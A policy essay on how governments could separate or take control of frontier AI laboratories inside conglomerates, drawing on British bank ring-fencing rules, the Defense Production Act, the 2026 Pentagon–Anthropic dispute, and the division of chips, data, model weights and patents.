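It is less clear that DeepMind could switch to this model. OpenAI and Anthropic built their research around rented machines and did not have to leave a parent company's systems. Their suppliers also had reasons to help them. Microsoft provided much of OpenAI's funding as well as its computing, so it gained when OpenAI did well. Google would have no such interest in a DeepMind that a government had seized, and might regard it as a publicly funded competitor. No government has taken over OpenAI or Anthropic, so their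 history cannot show whether a cloud company would keep supplying a laboratory after a takeover.

Narechania and Sitaraman recognise part of this problem. Because a separate cloud company can still refuse customers or charge them prohibitive prices, they would also require equal access and, in some cases, regulate prices. Such rules would protect DeepMind under a public owner too, as long as they covered governments as customers. But someone would have to check that Google obeyed them, which is the kind of supervision the Justice Department hoped a break-up would make unnecessary.

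## The case for contracts and government orders instead of a wall

A ring-fence and a full split both make a group reorganise before anyone knows whether a takeover will happen. Contracts and government orders avoid this. Britain's bank regulator increasingly relies on contracts that keep shared services running in a crisis. Some AI policy researchers expect the American government to control laboratories through orders and leave the companies as they are.

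### How the operational continuity rules work

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) wants to rely on its operational continuity rules instead of making ring-fenced banks get most group services from dedicated service companies. The rules let a bank share services with the rest of its group, provided the services would continue if part of the group failed. They cover only "critical services", those whose loss would seriously impede a main line of the bank's business or a function that the economy needs. Under the PRA's *Operational Continuity*, they apply to any bank that receives such services and has average assets above £10 billion, whether or not it is ring-fenced.

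A bank starts by cataloguing every critical service it depends on, as the Prudential Regulation Authority asks in its guidance. The catalogue lists the business each service supports, the supplier, the contract, the price, and the equipment and premises involved, including who owns them. The bank updates it at least once a year and must be able to search it quickly if the Bank of England asks.

The bank then needs contracts that stay in force during a failure. A supplier may not end, suspend or materially change a critical service because the bank or another company in its group is in financial trouble, or because the authorities are restructuring one of them. The bank can keep using the service for as long as it pays. If the group sells a business, the contracts should also let that business keep using the service for a reasonable time.

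A bank must also be able to draw up transitional service agreements, temporary contracts under which the old supplier serves a business until a new supplier can take over. If a group sold its mortgage business, for example, its data centre might keep running the mortgage accounts while the buyer built its own system. The PRA accepts that nobody can write these agreements in advance, because the terms depend on what has gone wrong, so the bank keeps ready the information needed to write them, such as measurable standards for each service and charges that an outsider could calculate.

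A supplier inside the group needs immediate access to cash, or assets it can quickly sell, worth at least two months of its fixed overheads for the critical services. The Prudential Regulation Authority previously set the minimum at six months. If the group has a ring-fenced bank, the supplier cannot keep this reserve with the investment bank. A supplier that is a separate company should also employ the senior people who run the service and pay most of their salaries, so that they do not leave with another part of the group.

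Software licences and patents can cause trouble when the parent has negotiated them for the whole group. A bank must show that it would keep access to them. If it cannot, the PRA may expect it to own or lease what it needs.

### What the regulator expects to save

The banks' main complaint is that the service-company rule has no minimum threshold. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *CP10/26* (2026), the rule has prevented ring-fenced banks from sharing property managers and junior lawyers with the rest of their groups, although losing a junior lawyer would not cause a bank to fail.

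The Prudential Regulation Authority estimates that deleting the shared-services rules would save the five affected groups between £28 million and £170 million a year. It started from the Treasury's 2013 forecast of the ring-fence's total operating cost, which is £560 million to £1.7 billion a year in today's prices. It attributed 10 to 20 per cent of that cost to rules on dealings within a group, and half of that share, or 5 to 10 per cent of the total, to the shared-services rules.

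These figures are rough because the banks gave the PRA no numbers for the savings, so it estimated the percentages itself. The costs banks reported in 2022 came to about £570 million in today's prices, which would put the saving at £29 million to £57 million. The PRA expects the saving to be near the bottom of its range. It did not subtract the one-off cost of reorganising, and groups that already rely on service companies would gain less. Even £170 million would be 0.7 per cent of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses in 2025.

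The PRA admits that ring-fenced banks would probably depend more on the rest of their groups. It also accepts a small remaining risk that the contracts could prove unenforceable if several things went wrong at once. It considers this risk manageable because the Bank of England tests the banks' plans and can order changes while the banks are still healthy.

No final decision is due until 2027, so the three rules still apply. Linklaters (2026), a law firm that welcomes the proposal, notes that the PRA can make the change in its own rulebook without waiting for Parliament.

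### Contracts for an AI unit

Similar rules for AI would make Alphabet list the companies that employ Gemini's researchers, own their machines and hold the model weights. Alphabet would then have to put the unit's supply of computing into contracts. That might take months, compared with several years for a British-style ring-fence. Researchers could keep working beside the people who build Search, so Google's objection that separation slows research would be much weaker.

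But the PRA's proposal would keep the retail bank ring-fenced as a separate company. The operational continuity rules do cover banks without a ring-fence, and even services that one department provides to another. But departments can only record those arrangements in internal paperwork, because a department cannot sue the company it belongs to. Microsoft AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions, so each would need at least a company that could sign contracts on its behalf.

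If a government acquired DeepMind, neither the continuity rules nor rule 9.2 would stop Alphabet from cutting it off for that reason, so an AI law would have to forbid this explicitly.

Payment is another difficulty, because a supplier has to continue only while its customer pays. DeepMind Technologies gets all its revenue from affiliates, so a state that took it over would have to start paying its bills almost at once. The two-month reserve would not help, because it protects against a supplier running out of money, which Alphabet is unlikely to do. The unit would need the reserve more than its parent would.

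### Soft nationalisation

Under "soft nationalisation", a government gradually gains control of AI laboratories through many partial measures while they remain privately owned. The government might require reports on training, restrict who can use a model, vet employees, influence how a laboratory uses its computing power, or buy a minority stake. People who expect the United States to do this argue that the government wants control over particular uses of AI, such as cyber operations and weapons, and can get it without owning the companies. They also think that seizing a laboratory inside Google or Meta would meet enormous legal and political resistance because its work is so closely tied to the rest of the company.

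The Cairo Review essay argues that this process has already begun in the United States. It predicts that the leading laboratories will become more like defence contractors, which are privately owned but hold security clearances and give the government priority in a crisis. Washington's dealings with Anthropic in 2026 are the best test so far, although Anthropic has no parent company with other businesses.

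In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models to the military, but its contract prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused to drop either condition. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing private industry, if the company did not agree by that Friday.

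On Friday, the administration apparently dropped that threat. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its services, the legal-affairs site Lawfare reported. President Trump also told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, with different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked them on 26 March. In late August she ruled that neither the Constitution nor the statute the government had used allowed it to penalise Anthropic mainly for criticising the administration's views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

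The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington because the Pentagon had also relied on a 2018 law on government purchasing security, which sends such disputes directly to that court (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The Pentagon still listed Anthropic as a risk in early September (OECD, *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling*, 2026).

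The Pentagon wanted Claude on its own terms, but its harshest measure meant giving Claude up, so it failed as a way of controlling Anthropic. It may have worked better on the rest of the industry. By the time of Hegseth's ultimatum, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Other parts of the government kept using Anthropic's technology. The Cairo Review essay cites reports in June that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, the company's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

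The government was more successful when it only wanted to stop something. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which customers did not get back until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Officials believed that someone had found a way round the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5. They did not publish the details, and Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify such a broad restriction. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business had reportedly raised the alarm. The government forced the withdrawal without owning Anthropic or settling its disagreement with the company.

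An executive order in the same month set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order rejects any licensing requirement. But AI executives reportedly came to believe the government expected early access, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October article calls the result a licensing system in practice. The arrangement gives officials time to test a model and object to its release, but Anthropic and OpenAI still decide what to build.

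### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act gives American presidents their broadest power over private industry, but it no longer allows them to seize property. Congress let that part of the original law expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president therefore could not use the act to take over DeepMind or confiscate Google's data centres.

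The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts of the Defense Production Act that remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to increase the supply of essential goods. Title VII includes powers to organise voluntary agreements between companies and to demand information. President Biden used the power to demand information in a 2023 order that made AI developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights. The government has since withdrawn the order.

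Title I matters most for control of a laboratory. The government regularly uses it to have its orders filled first when it buys something a company already sells, including software. Title I also lets the president compel a company to accept a new contract, and direct how it allocates materials, services and facilities. The government rationed metals such as aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, but it has barely used the allocation power since, so its limits are uncertain. The president also has to find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

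Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the act's reach depends on whether the government demands an existing product or a new one. If Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to supply the same Claude model without the two contractual restrictions, the government could have argued that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of its service and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad allocation power slightly favours the government here.

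An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. By default, federal regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if a developer's training choices count as speech, a question courts have not settled.

The act is therefore strongest for models a laboratory already offers and weakest for research it has not done. This seriously limits a state that wants to direct a frontier laboratory, because most of the important decisions there concern the next model. The act's priority power also excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to make a researcher stay.

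Most of the act's powers are temporary as well, and they lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved their expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The change was part of a stopgap budget that became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). In October the administration put the act to a new use, fuel supplies, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported. A House bill would extend the powers to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The committee responsible approved it 41–0 in April.

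A legal threat can change a company's behaviour even if it would fail in court. Rozenshtein notes that refusing an order can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order. Such compliance works well for a government that wants quick access to an existing model, but is less useful for a training run that takes months, since a court could intervene halfway through.

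### Stopping a laboratory and running one

A government can order Google to postpone a model, restrict its customers or supply the Pentagon first, and can check fairly easily whether Google has obeyed. But Google's managers would still choose the experiments, assign the machines and control access to the model weights. If the government ordered them to train a safer successor and they made little progress, officials would struggle to tell deliberate delay from ordinary difficulty. Officials could issue another order, but they could not replace the managers or do the work themselves. To run the laboratory, the state would need authority over its people and machines.

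Supporters of soft nationalisation can reply that a state rarely needs to run a laboratory. The government can keep a dangerous model off the market and buy a useful one. A takeover would still leave the state dependent on engineers to do the work, whereas orders leave the laboratory's pay, managers and funding in place. These arguments are convincing for everything the US government demanded of AI companies in 2026 except Claude without restrictions. Even in that dispute, a takeover would have been a disproportionate way to change two clauses in a contract.

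The argument for a separate unit is strongest when the state cannot trust the people who receive its orders. Suppose a company had hidden evidence that its model was helping attackers, or had lost control of who could copy the weights. The government could order the managers to fix the problem, but it would be relying on the people who had caused or concealed it. The government would need to put someone else in charge, and that person would need staff, computing power and access to the weights from the first day.

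Orders are also less precise at a conglomerate than they were at Anthropic, which had no search engine or phone software that relied on the withdrawn models. Ordering Google to withdraw Gemini could disrupt every Google product that uses it. If the government designated Google a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon might lose Google's cloud services as well as its AI. A regulator could limit the damage by requiring Google to keep an older model ready for its products, which would be a small degree of separation and much cheaper than a ring-fence.

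Contracts and orders would be more useful for preparing a takeover than for replacing one. Washington might be able to use the compelled-contract power to make Google supply computing to DeepMind after the state had taken it over by other means. The government's legal position is strongest when it orders an existing product, and Google already sells cloud computing. Google would still have grounds to sue, and the power might expire before the case ended.

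British banking law has a more dependable version. When the Bank of England transfers a failing bank to a new owner, the Banking Act 2009 requires companies in the bank's old group to keep providing the services the bank needs, for reasonable payment. A similar duty for AI would apply from the moment of a takeover, whatever the parent's contracts said, and would cost the parent almost nothing until then. But to fulfil it, Alphabet would have to give DeepMind enough machines to train its next model while keeping enough to run Search.

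## Whether computing can be divided between parent and unit

Google's engineers can already assign a group of machines to DeepMind. Making that assignment last through a takeover would be harder, because the people running the machines might work for the company that had just lost DeepMind. A workable division would also have to leave Google with enough machines, and the models, to run Search and its other products.

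### How a frontier unit uses its parent's machines

Google trains Gemini on chips it designs, called tensor processing units (TPUs). *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company links them. Each rack holds a "cube" of 64 chips. Optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to steer light between fibres, connect the cubes into a "pod" that works as one large computer. A pod of Ironwood, the 2025 generation, has 9,216 chips in 144 cubes.

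The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, can pick cubes from anywhere in the pod. Many jobs use about 2,000 chips, or 32 cubes, so an Ironwood pod can run four such jobs at once and keep 16 cubes to replace any that fail.

Dividing a pod would waste some of this capacity. Suppose a ring-fence gave DeepMind 57 of the 144 cubes, about 40 per cent, and left 87 for the rest of Google. DeepMind could run one job of that size and Google two, so the pod would run three instead of four. The remaining 48 cubes could run smaller jobs, but neither side would have enough left for a fourth large job. The waste would be smaller if each side took whole pods.

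Dividing the machines by building would be safer still. Inside a pod, whoever controls the optical switches can change the boundary in milliseconds by reconnecting the cubes. With separate buildings, each side could have its own locks, cooling and power supply.

DeepMind would need more than one building, though. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), Google's technical report on an earlier generation of models, describes a training run that used several pods of 8,960 chips each, spread across more than one data centre. Each pod processed a different part of the training data, and the pods combined their results before the next step. The unit would therefore need both the sites and the network between them. A single program directed every chip. After a takeover, the state's engineers could manage training from one place, but anyone at the parent who could lock them out of that program could stop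 the whole run.

Deliberately slow repairs would be harder to notice. Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini run several times an hour. Each time, the system dropped the affected group of chips, lost tens of seconds, and continued at about 97 per cent of full speed while the group recovered. If Google's technicians took slightly longer over repairs, the delay would look much like normal variation unless DeepMind had kept its own records of failures and repair times since well before the takeover.

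The amount of capital spending involved makes computing harder to divide. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 21 per cent more than its operations brought in, and that the company sold $12.4 billion in shares and $28.7 billion in notes during the quarter. If DeepMind had to cover only a tenth of that capital spending, it would need about $5 billion every three months.

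*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion in spending commitments, some running past 2031. Not all of that is for AI, but if Alphabet divided its data centres, it would also have to divide many of these agreements, and its suppliers and lenders would want to know which company owed them money.

### What the parent would lose

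More of Google's products depend on the shared machines than on Gemini. TPUs contain circuits that Google first designed for recommendation models, which help choose advertisements, rank search results and suggest YouTube videos. Jouppi and colleagues report that such models still made up about a quarter of the work on one generation of TPUs in 2022. A state that seized all the TPUs because DeepMind used them would disrupt parts of Google that could manage without Gemini.

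The products that do use Gemini have very large audiences. In 2025, Gemini models served more than 1.5 billion people a month through AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, according to *Gemini 2.5*. Google has also built Gemini into Gmail and Docs. These features would keep working immediately after a takeover, because Google's servers would still hold copies of the current models, unless the state ordered Google to stop using them. The features would gradually fall behind if DeepMind stopped supplying new models.

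Google's products would still depend on DeepMind's larger models even if they used only the smaller ones, because Google trains the smaller Gemini models partly by distillation from a larger one. A product team that lost access to DeepMind's best model could not use it to train its next small model.

Some users have changed models fairly quickly. In June 2026, about three months after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported the Pentagon's statement that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Google would have to replace Gemini for far more people. But Anthropic already runs Claude on TPUs, so Google could offer Claude in Search without rebuilding its data centres, if Anthropic agreed and there were enough machines. Google would lose customers to competitors, but Search could also go back to showing ordinary links, as it did for two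 decades, and people could still open their documents without an AI assistant.

A licence from DeepMind back to Google would reduce the damage. Microsoft does not control OpenAI, but it has used OpenAI's models in its office software and has a comparable licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that this licence would no longer be exclusive. Google's licence would have to cover DeepMind's new models as well as the ones Google already had.

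Each side could harm the other, so both would have a reason to cooperate, but the unit would be more vulnerable. Google could run its products on last year's models for months, whereas the unit's training runs would stop as soon as Google cut the power. Without a legal duty to keep supplying computing, Google would have the stronger position in any dispute.

### Three ways to hold the machines

The unit could own its clusters of linked machines, a service company could own all the conglomerate's machines, or the unit could rent machines from its parent. In practice, these options differ mainly in who would control the things that keep a cluster running.

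| | Unit owns its clusters | Service company owns all the machines | Unit rents from its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords | The unit's administrators | The service company's administrators, with separate accounts for each customer | The unit for its own accounts, the parent for the machines and network underneath |
| Maintenance staff | The unit's employees or contractors | The service company's employees | The parent's employees |
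| Chip supply | The unit, buying from the parent or from outside makers | The service company, for both customers | The parent |
| Power contracts | The unit | The service company | The parent |

Owning the machines would give the state most on the first day. It could run existing models and continue training without asking the parent, and Search would keep whatever machines the unit did not own. But DeepMind would still have to buy the next generation of TPUs from Google or change to another design, and old machines lose their value quickly. By the figures in Jouppi and colleagues, an Ironwood pod has about ten times the peak performance of the best pod from two years earlier. A contract that promised DeepMind a fixed number of chips would soon be worth little, so it would have to promise a share of each new generation.

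xAI could own its clusters more easily because it uses Nvidia chips, which a new owner could go on buying from outside the group. But it would matter exactly which company held them. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. If those machines belonged to xAI at the time of a takeover, the state would become the landlord of one of xAI's main competitors. It could collect the rent or, once the contracts allowed, use the machines for xAI's own research, but not both.

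Even a rich laboratory may not want to own all its computing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments after the third quarter. Yet under its new programme, Anthropic Direct, other companies will find the sites, secure the power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes another arrangement, in which an Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from the chip company Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash rent. A ring-fenced unit with "its own" clusters would probably depend on similar leases. These would help in a takeover as long as the parent was not the landlord and the landlords could not end the leases over a change of owner.

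With a service company, the group would not have to split its pods. The company would employ the technicians, and ideally the chip designers too, since otherwise Google could design its next TPU to suit Search. The company's contracts would guarantee each customer a share of the machines. DeepMind could lend idle capacity to Search and take it back at short notice, which would preserve much of the flexibility Google has now.

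The hard part is deciding who should own the service company after a takeover. If Alphabet kept it, Alphabet would appoint the directors, who could favour Search. If the state took it along with DeepMind, the government would control the machines behind Google's advertising and email, which a ring-fence is meant to prevent. The least bad option is probably to let Alphabet keep the shares but require an independent board, as at Oncor, and a regulator who can overrule the board. Any change that could cut off either customer should need approval from both DeepMind's security staff and Google's, so that no single administrator could make it alone.

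Renting from the parent would be the quickest and cheapest option, because no machines would have to move. It would also be the most likely to fail after a hostile takeover. DeepMind could encrypt its stored files with keys that Google did not have, but Google's staff could still disconnect the machines or leave broken ones unrepaired. A court could order them to stop, but if Britain had carried out the takeover, much of the litigation would have to take place in America, where most of Google's data centres are.

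### How OpenAI and Anthropic rent

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a market-news site's tally of announced contracts, puts OpenAI's contracts for rented machines at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The figures include maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. Anthropic's total is similar, and much more is known about the terms of its contracts because it has filed to go public.

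Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, whether or not it uses the machines. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that never arrives. These terms mainly protect the suppliers, who must build data centres years before the customer has paid for them.

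Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI business protect neither side for long. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity arrives, which it expects this month. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If DeepMind rented from Google on those terms, the state would have three months after a takeover to find other computing capacity for DeepMind's research. It is unclear whether OpenAI is better protected, because by AIStockWire's count, public documents omit the cancellation terms for about 94 per cent of its contracts by value.

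Some companies that rent out computing power also compete with their customers. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first, and might learn about its plans from how it uses their machines. The same companies own shares in Anthropic, so they would lose money if it failed. After taking over an AI unit, the state could give the parent a similar incentive by leaving it some non-voting shares in the unit.

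Anthropic's main defence is to have several suppliers. Its software can spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, an ability that Forlini reports took years of investment. OpenAI has been adding suppliers too. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that it agreed in November to use 457 megawatts of AMD-based capacity from a smaller cloud company over six years. Neither laboratory would be safe if its largest supplier left, but both could continue part of their work elsewhere.

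If DeepMind rented computing only from Google, it would have no other supplier to turn to. A regulator could require it to do a fifth of its training elsewhere while it still belonged to Alphabet, so that it would have working accounts, tested software and engineers who knew the other system before it needed them. Alphabet would object, correctly, that this was slower and more expensive than using its own TPUs. DeepMind might not have to change chips, however. Anthropic has ordered TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 from a group of providers that includes Google, so by then other companies may have TPUs to rent.

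Renting also leaves whoever takes over the tenant with large debts. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic can pay from its revenue and savings, but if a government took control, customers might leave while the minimum payments stayed the same.

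The company that supplies the computing also has to raise money. In November, Oracle had to assure investors that its OpenAI contract was fully funded after it raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Alphabet has far more income than Oracle, but its recent sales of shares and notes show that it too needs outside investors to keep building at this speed. If a takeover frightened them, Alphabet might be unable to deliver new machines to DeepMind on time even if it wanted to.

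### Whether two months would be long enough

A service company would need cash of its own, because either customer might stop paying during a dispute. The British bank rule requires at least enough to cover two months' fixed overheads.

Suppose a group's service company spends $24 billion a year on power, leases, staff and repairs. Its reserve, one sixth of that, is $4 billion. The AI unit uses a quarter of the machines, so it normally pays $500 million a month, and the parent pays the other $1.5 billion. If both stopped paying, the reserve would last two months. If only the parent stopped, it would last about 80 days. If only the unit stopped, perhaps because the legislature had not yet approved the money, it would last eight months. The last case is the most likely, since the parent would need the same machines for its own products. The bank rule would therefore protect quite well against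 late payment.

Two months would be much less useful if the unit had to move to another site. Engineers regularly save the state of a training run so they can restart it after a failure, and they could probably copy that saved state to the new site within days. Finding an equally large cluster would take much longer. Anthropic signed its agreement with Microsoft in November 2025, and the minimum spending began a year later. Its deals with SpaceX were unusually fast, but about seven months still separate the first agreement, in May, from the expected delivery of the last machines. Two months would be enough only if a suitable cluster with the same kind of chips were already available. On different chips, engineers would also have to rewrite and test the parts of the software they had tuned for the old ones.

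Replacing custom chips would take even longer. Jouppi and colleagues say it takes two to three years to design, manufacture and install a new chip. The service company's overheads for that period would be $48 billion to $72 billion, not including the new chips. The whole $4 billion reserve equals about a week of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. The unit could buy chips from Nvidia or AMD instead of designing its own, but it would have to compete for deliveries with laboratories that had ordered long before.

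A better rule would base the reserve on the unit's share of the costs and on the time it needs to move. In the example, a year of the unit's payments would be $6 billion, only 50% more than the bank rule requires. That would cover a move to rented machines if the unit had the right to keep using its existing ones until the new ones worked. It would not cover developing a replacement for the TPU, so the unit would also need the right to buy each new generation of the parent's chips for at least three years after a takeover.

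## Who would hold the data, the model weights and the patents

Only one side can use a chip at a time, so the state and the parent would have to settle who gets each one, but both could keep copies of the data, the model weights and the code. That would make it easier for Google to carry on after losing DeepMind, but much harder for the state to be the only holder of DeepMind's technology.

### Data about users

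European data protection law puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For most Google services, the controller is Google Ireland Limited for users in the EU and Google LLC, an American company, for users in Britain. A state that took over DeepMind Technologies would not get either company's records of searches, emails and Gemini conversations. It would have to ask Google for them, and the law would often require Google to refuse.

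The main obstacle is purpose limitation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, a company must tell people why it is collecting their data and generally cannot reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the two purposes are linked, what users would expect and how sensitive the data is. A Gmail user might expect Google to improve its spam filter with their emails, but not to train a government's AI model on them. Existing consent would not help much, because consent has to cover a specific purpose, users must know which organisation they are giving it to, and they can withdraw it at any time.

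In 2017 Britain's data regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law by giving DeepMind 1.6 million patients' records to test an app for detecting kidney injury. Patients would not have expected their records to be used this way, even though the app was meant for hospital care. Using Google's data for a state's general-purpose model would be much further from the reason people provided it.

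Governments can pass exceptions to purpose limitation. The GDPR lets EU or national law authorise reuse for purposes such as national security if this is necessary and proportionate, and a 2025 British reform treats some disclosures for public security as compatible with the original purpose. But neither the British Parliament nor the US Congress can change what EU law requires of Google's Irish company. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could obtain the data. The court would probably be at least as wary if the US government owned the laboratory that received it.

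If xAI's holding company still owns X, a takeover would also give the state X users' private messages, which might be more data than it wanted. The data controller would be the same company with a new shareholder, so no data would be transferred, but the limits on the purposes the data could be used for would still apply. Those limits have already restricted xAI. In 2024, after Ireland's regulator went to court, X agreed to stop using a set of Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI's model.

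An AI unit may not need the raw records. The parent could keep users' conversations, run the unit's tests on them and send back scores, along with examples stripped of personal details. Researchers would learn less than they do now, and personal details are hard to remove reliably, but Google would not have to hand a government the records of billions of people. The weights may also contain some personal data, because models sometimes memorise training data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous.

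### Licensed, scraped and generated data

Google also licenses training material from websites such as Reddit. Such licences can forbid the buyer to pass the material on, or end when the buyer changes owner. A ring-fencing law could require the group to sign new licences that let both the unit and the parent use the material after a takeover.

Moving scraped web pages to another company is easy, but the new copy may need its own legal justification. EU law lets commercial developers copy pages they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. Britain's copyright exception covers only non-commercial research, and American courts are still working out when training counts as fair use. A state that took over a whole company would also become liable for its past mistakes, which can be expensive. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books.

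An independent DeepMind might find it harder to collect new web pages than to keep old ones. Websites let Google's crawler copy their pages because they want to appear in Search. DeepMind would need its own crawler, and many sites would have no reason to allow it.

Developers also train models on text written by other models, such as computer-checked solutions to mathematics problems. This material contains little personal data. American copyright generally requires a human author, so the owner would have to protect the material through secrecy and contracts. It needs nearly as much protection as the weights, because a competitor could train its own model on it to imitate the model that wrote it, a technique called distillation.

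### Why a takeover would not give exclusive control

A model can be copied quickly, unlike a factory. One with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard drive. A connection of ten gigabits per second could copy it in under half an hour.

A state that took over DeepMind would have the model weights, but Alphabet would have them too, because Google has to keep copies of Gemini in its data centres to answer users' questions. Some customers also run Gemini on machines in their own buildings. Google has published the weights of its smaller Gemma models, and nobody can take back the copies already downloaded.

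This would matter little if the state wanted to use the models itself or direct the next stage of research. But if the state had stepped in because a model was dangerous, it would want to remove Alphabet's copies, which would conflict with the aim of leaving the parent's business intact.

To get exclusive control, the state would have to make Alphabet delete its copies of the model, including backups, versions saved during training and compressed versions for smaller machines. Inspectors could check every machine on Alphabet's list, but they could not prove that the list was complete. In a much smaller case in 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, delete face-recognition models trained on users' photos, and accepted the company's written confirmation that it had done so. Such confirmation would be less reliable from a company that thinks the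 state has unfairly taken a model worth billions.

Encryption would help if the group had used it from the start, because any unencrypted copy made earlier would still work. The unit could store weights only in encrypted form and keep the keys in a few tamper-resistant devices, which would release a key only to a machine that proved it was running approved software. Whoever controlled those devices could make every encrypted copy useless by destroying the keys. But Google designs its own chips and writes much of the software that would provide the proof, so inspectors would have to examine both.

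Auditors could also look for past copying. A record of logins and large transfers is useful evidence if someone outside the parent's control keeps it. It is less useful against an administrator who can turn off the recording, or who copies the weights slowly over several weeks.

The state would also need limits on models derived from the originals. If Alphabet fine-tuned Gemini by training it further for a particular task, most of the weights would stay close to the originals, and an inspector with both sets could compare them. Distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers, is much harder to detect because the new model has its own weights and may have a different design. Inspectors would have to trace the source of its training data. They could also hide statistical patterns in the original model's answers and test the suspect model for them, but paraphrasing the answers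 might remove the patterns.

Exclusive control is most realistic for models the parent has never served to users. A ring-fence could keep each new model's weights on the unit's own machines until independent directors, like the proxy holders in foreign-owned defence companies, approved their release. In a takeover, the state would have the newest model to itself while Google Search kept running on older ones. This would not help if a danger were discovered after release, because the state would then have to order the parent to withdraw the model and rely on the parent to comply.

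### Patents, code and the licence-back

Patents would cause the least trouble. A company can transfer them to its AI unit in writing, and patent offices keep public registers of owners. The state might not need them, because in the United States a patent owner can seek compensation when the government uses an invention but generally cannot block that use. Britain has a similar power called Crown use. Patents also have not kept competitors out of AI, since Google's rivals all built on the transformer even though Google has an American patent on it.

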